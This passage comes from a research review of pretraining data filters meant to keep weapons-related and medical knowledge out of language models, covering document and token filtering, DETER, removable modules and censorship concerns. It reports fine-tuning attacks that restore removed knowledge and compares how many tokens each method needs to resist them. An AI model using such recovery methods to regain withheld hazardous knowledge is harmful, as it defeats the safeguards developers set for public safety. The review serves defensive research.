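The team had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so it had Claude write harmful ones that answered WMDP questions and harmless ones that answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94. Running the prompted classifier, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. It also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with the list of names, or with the prompted classifier as a second step.

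The names brought no consistent improvement. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, but using it as the second step made the filter useless. The trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A developer who chooses a filter by its score on artificial documents could easily end up with one that doesn't work.

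The fine-tuned classifier on its own lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the team measured what was left of the model's lead over guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The reported 33% reduction is therefore a third of that lead, or 2.9 percentage points. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering removed about half of a larger lead. WMDP also has no questions on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the experiment didn't test whether the filter worked for those.

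At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on mathematics, programming, prose, general knowledge or natural science. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology. They tried several thresholds and reported the full comparison for one of them, which may make the result look slightly better than a fresh test would. They did not test whether fine-tuning or text in the prompt could restore the missing knowledge, and they do not say whether Anthropic trained any released Claude model this way.

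### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to discard a whole page to remove one paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter would have had to discard a good deal of English text to keep the French out. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, and tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology.

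To label individual tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). Its neighbours then get the same label if they activate any medical feature at all, and the process repeats until it adds no more tokens. In the phrase "insert the catheter", this can label all three words, not just "catheter".

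Labelling the whole corpus this way would take too much computation, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. Whether "virus" is a medical term depends on the words on both sides of it, so the classifier combines two small language models, one of which processes the text backwards. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on the much larger ModernBERT-Large. A developer may not find suitable features for every hazardous subject, but token classifiers trained instead on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse.

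The filter can then act in two ways. Let mₜ be 1 if token t is medical and 0 if it is not. Loss masking changes the ordinary pretraining loss to

L(θ) = − Σₜ (1 − mₜ) log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so the model gets no training in predicting medical tokens, although they remain in the context for predicting later ones. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. Suppose a developer wants to hide the source of Arqous, the invented spice, and the corpus contains the sentence "Arqous comes from celery stalks and goes well with fish." With masking, training skips the prediction of "celery stalks", but the model still processes those words before predicting "fish" and may come to associate them with Arqous. With removal, it processes only blanks there, at the price of a less coherent sentence.

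In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in performance on medicine. Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The largest model used about 30 times that amount with document filtering and more than 7,000 times that amount with token removal. Both ratios grew with model size.

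The figure of 7,000 is probably rough, because it seems to lie outside the measured range. In training runs of this kind, computation grows with about the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model took roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. Masking also acts directly on the loss, so a high loss on medical text is unsurprising.

Their other tests are more convincing. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not fall. Token filtering reduced biology scores slightly. On common health questions, the token-filtered models scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered one, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

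Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. After token removal, an attacker needed about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after RMU, the unlearning method, to bring the largest model's medical loss down to the unfiltered level. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. But under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining.

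Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold so that it removes more text, but this makes the model worse at other tasks.

### DETER and training against a subject

A model trained on filtered data receives no training on how to treat the missing subject, but it may still learn something about that subject from documents that the filter missed or that mention it in passing. DETER, a method by Glarou and Jaggi, uses the removed documents to train the model against the subject during pretraining.

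A classifier ranks the documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the corpus. The most medical quarter of the removed text becomes the forget set. Pretraining runs normally on the rest of the corpus, but after every 50 steps it takes one suppression step on the forget set. The suppression step minimises

L_F(θ) = Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the ordinary pretraining loss with the sign reversed. Minimising it makes the actual next words less probable. Because this increases the ordinary loss, the technique is known as gradient ascent. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are

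ordinary step, on the filtered corpus: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

suppression step, on the forget set: θ ← θ − cη ∇L_F(θ)

where η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. It was 5 in most runs and 3 for the largest model.

Suppose the forget set includes a recipe for making Arqous. Filtering would leave the recipe out, but the model could still learn the secret from a botany paper that slipped through. DETER lowers the probability of the recipe's words, in the hope that this also weakens what the model learns from the botany paper. There is some evidence that suppression carries over to other texts, since the models became worse at predicting medical papers and exam answers from outside the forget set.

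Gradient ascent has a poor reputation in unlearning because it tends to damage a finished model's general abilities. In DETER, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and seems to limit the damage. The algorithm that updates the model's parameters keeps running averages of past updates, and it needs separate averages for the two kinds of step. When a model with 224 million parameters was trained with shared averages, its loss on biology text rose by 54, compared with 2 with separate averages. Sharing them also seemed to suppress medical knowledge more strongly, but nearly all of the extra suppression vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

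Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
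| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. Its general loss was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. It hurt performance on biology more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering or RMU.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had processed in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with almost 150 times as many. The test also probably doesn't measure mainly medical knowledge. The document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. It can hardly have learned medicine from that, and may mostly have picked up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers.

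A longer attack gives a better idea of how much knowledge came back. During it, the DETER models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but by the end they were no worse than the token-filtered ones. So the factor of 20 probably overstates how much harder DETER makes it to recover medical knowledge.

Token filtering also does less well in the table than in Rathi and Radford's own tests. Token-filtered models needed at most 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as document-filtered ones, whereas Rathi and Radford's largest model needed almost nine times as much. The two studies used different model sizes and removed different shares of the text, which may explain the gap.

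DETER also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly ranks a harmless paper as highly medical, the model does not learn from the paper and is also trained against its content. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, and they pretrained each model only once.

### Parameters that a developer can switch off

A developer can confine what a model learns from dangerous text to a few parameters and then delete those parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of every layer for biology while training a model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters. The team switched those parameters off for some of the articles labelled as other subjects and trained normally on the rest. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The main advantage is that labels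 can be incomplete, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to restore the biology knowledge, the same number as after strict document filtering and more than the 50 needed after the unlearning method RMU. The method made training about 5% less efficient. It was tested here on a small model, with only 254 million parameters.

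### What developers report

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the data for these two open-weight models to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI used only about half of several biology datasets. Neither document gives the number of documents removed or the effect on the models' knowledge.

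OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much the filter contributed. Moonshot AI's unverified figures on hacking for Kimi K3.1 Pro are more informative here.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the training corpus of Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. The section on filtering describes nothing aimed at CBRN knowledge, though the company says that detection tailored to individual harms will come in future. Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited, but it defines "limited" relative to comparable open-weight models. If those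 models also learned from unfiltered biology, Beam could have a good deal of dangerous knowledge and still receive that rating.

### The loss to medicine and defence

The most obvious objection to all these methods is that vaccine researchers and security teams need the knowledge that a filter removes. Imprecise filters make this worse. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

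The evidence from finished models is mildly reassuring. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in natural science. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3, one of its strongest models at the time, on a benchmark of health conversations. But advising patients is very different from virology research, and later training may have made up for gaps in the data.

A developer could also keep the knowledge and restrict who can use it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend removable parameters to several subjects at once. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training separate filtered models for the five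 combinations they tested would have taken five times as much computation.

With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. This held in further tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered one, although the attack used only about 500,000 tokens. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar design for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

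This works well for a hosted model if the company can verify its users. It does little for open-weight models, because the developer must either release the virology module to everybody or withhold it from everybody, including independent researchers. A developer can justify that loss to researchers only if the risk of misuse is serious enough.

### Inferring what is missing

A model might also infer the missing facts, as GPT-3.5 did with Paris in *Connecting the Dots*. The new experiments provide some evidence against this. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, both in Rathi and Radford's tests and in those of Roland and colleagues. If models were inferring the missing facts, the difference should have shrunk, because larger models should be better at inference. But the largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, and *Connecting the Dots* found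 that smaller models were worse at such inference, so the trend could reverse in models larger than those tested.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a model could reason its way to a missing fact, but reply that it would have to write out many of the steps, which gives safety classifiers more to detect. That helps only where someone is running classifiers. DETER may offer more protection for open-weight models, since it trains against the subject, not just particular documents, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether it prevents this kind of inference.

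### Whether a model needs bad examples

Removing harmful text may make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford cite two studies, including *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), that found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. This may be because a model that has seen few insults doesn't recognise them.

To see whether the same applies to technical knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. They suggest the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is harder to recognise because it consists largely of ordinary words used in a hostile way.

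The result depends on the filtering method, however. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so the objection partly holds for document filters. The token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might be able to make such a model refuse a whole field but not just the dangerous part of it.

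### The same tools in a censor's hands

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, object that these methods can serve political censorship. A filter that removes texts about nerve agents can also remove texts about a massacre, and better classifiers let a censor target viewpoints as well as keywords. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out politically "problematic" information before training. They also argue that censorship spreads through training data. Western models have given censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese text available for training reflects government control.

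Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they call for competition between models, better auditing and public education, and for researchers to consider how others might misuse their methods. They concede that filtering is the hardest of these tools to misuse, since it takes access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power. A government can get much the same result more easily by ordering companies to train their models to refuse, so the methods in this section add only modestly to what a state censor can already do.

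Filtering is harder to notice than refusal. When a chatbot declines to discuss an event, users can tell that there is something to look up elsewhere, but they get no such sign from a model that never learned of the event. Token filtering could remove only the few sentences about the event from a history book and keep the rest. Users can get around the gap by pasting in an article, as they can with dual-use biology, but only if they know that the event happened.

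Developers could make such misuse easier to detect by publishing what their filters target and how much text they remove from each category. Publishing the full list of removed documents would be safer for political subjects than for weapons, where it would show attackers which documents to look for. An independent auditor could check both, but only if developers agreed to give it confidential access.
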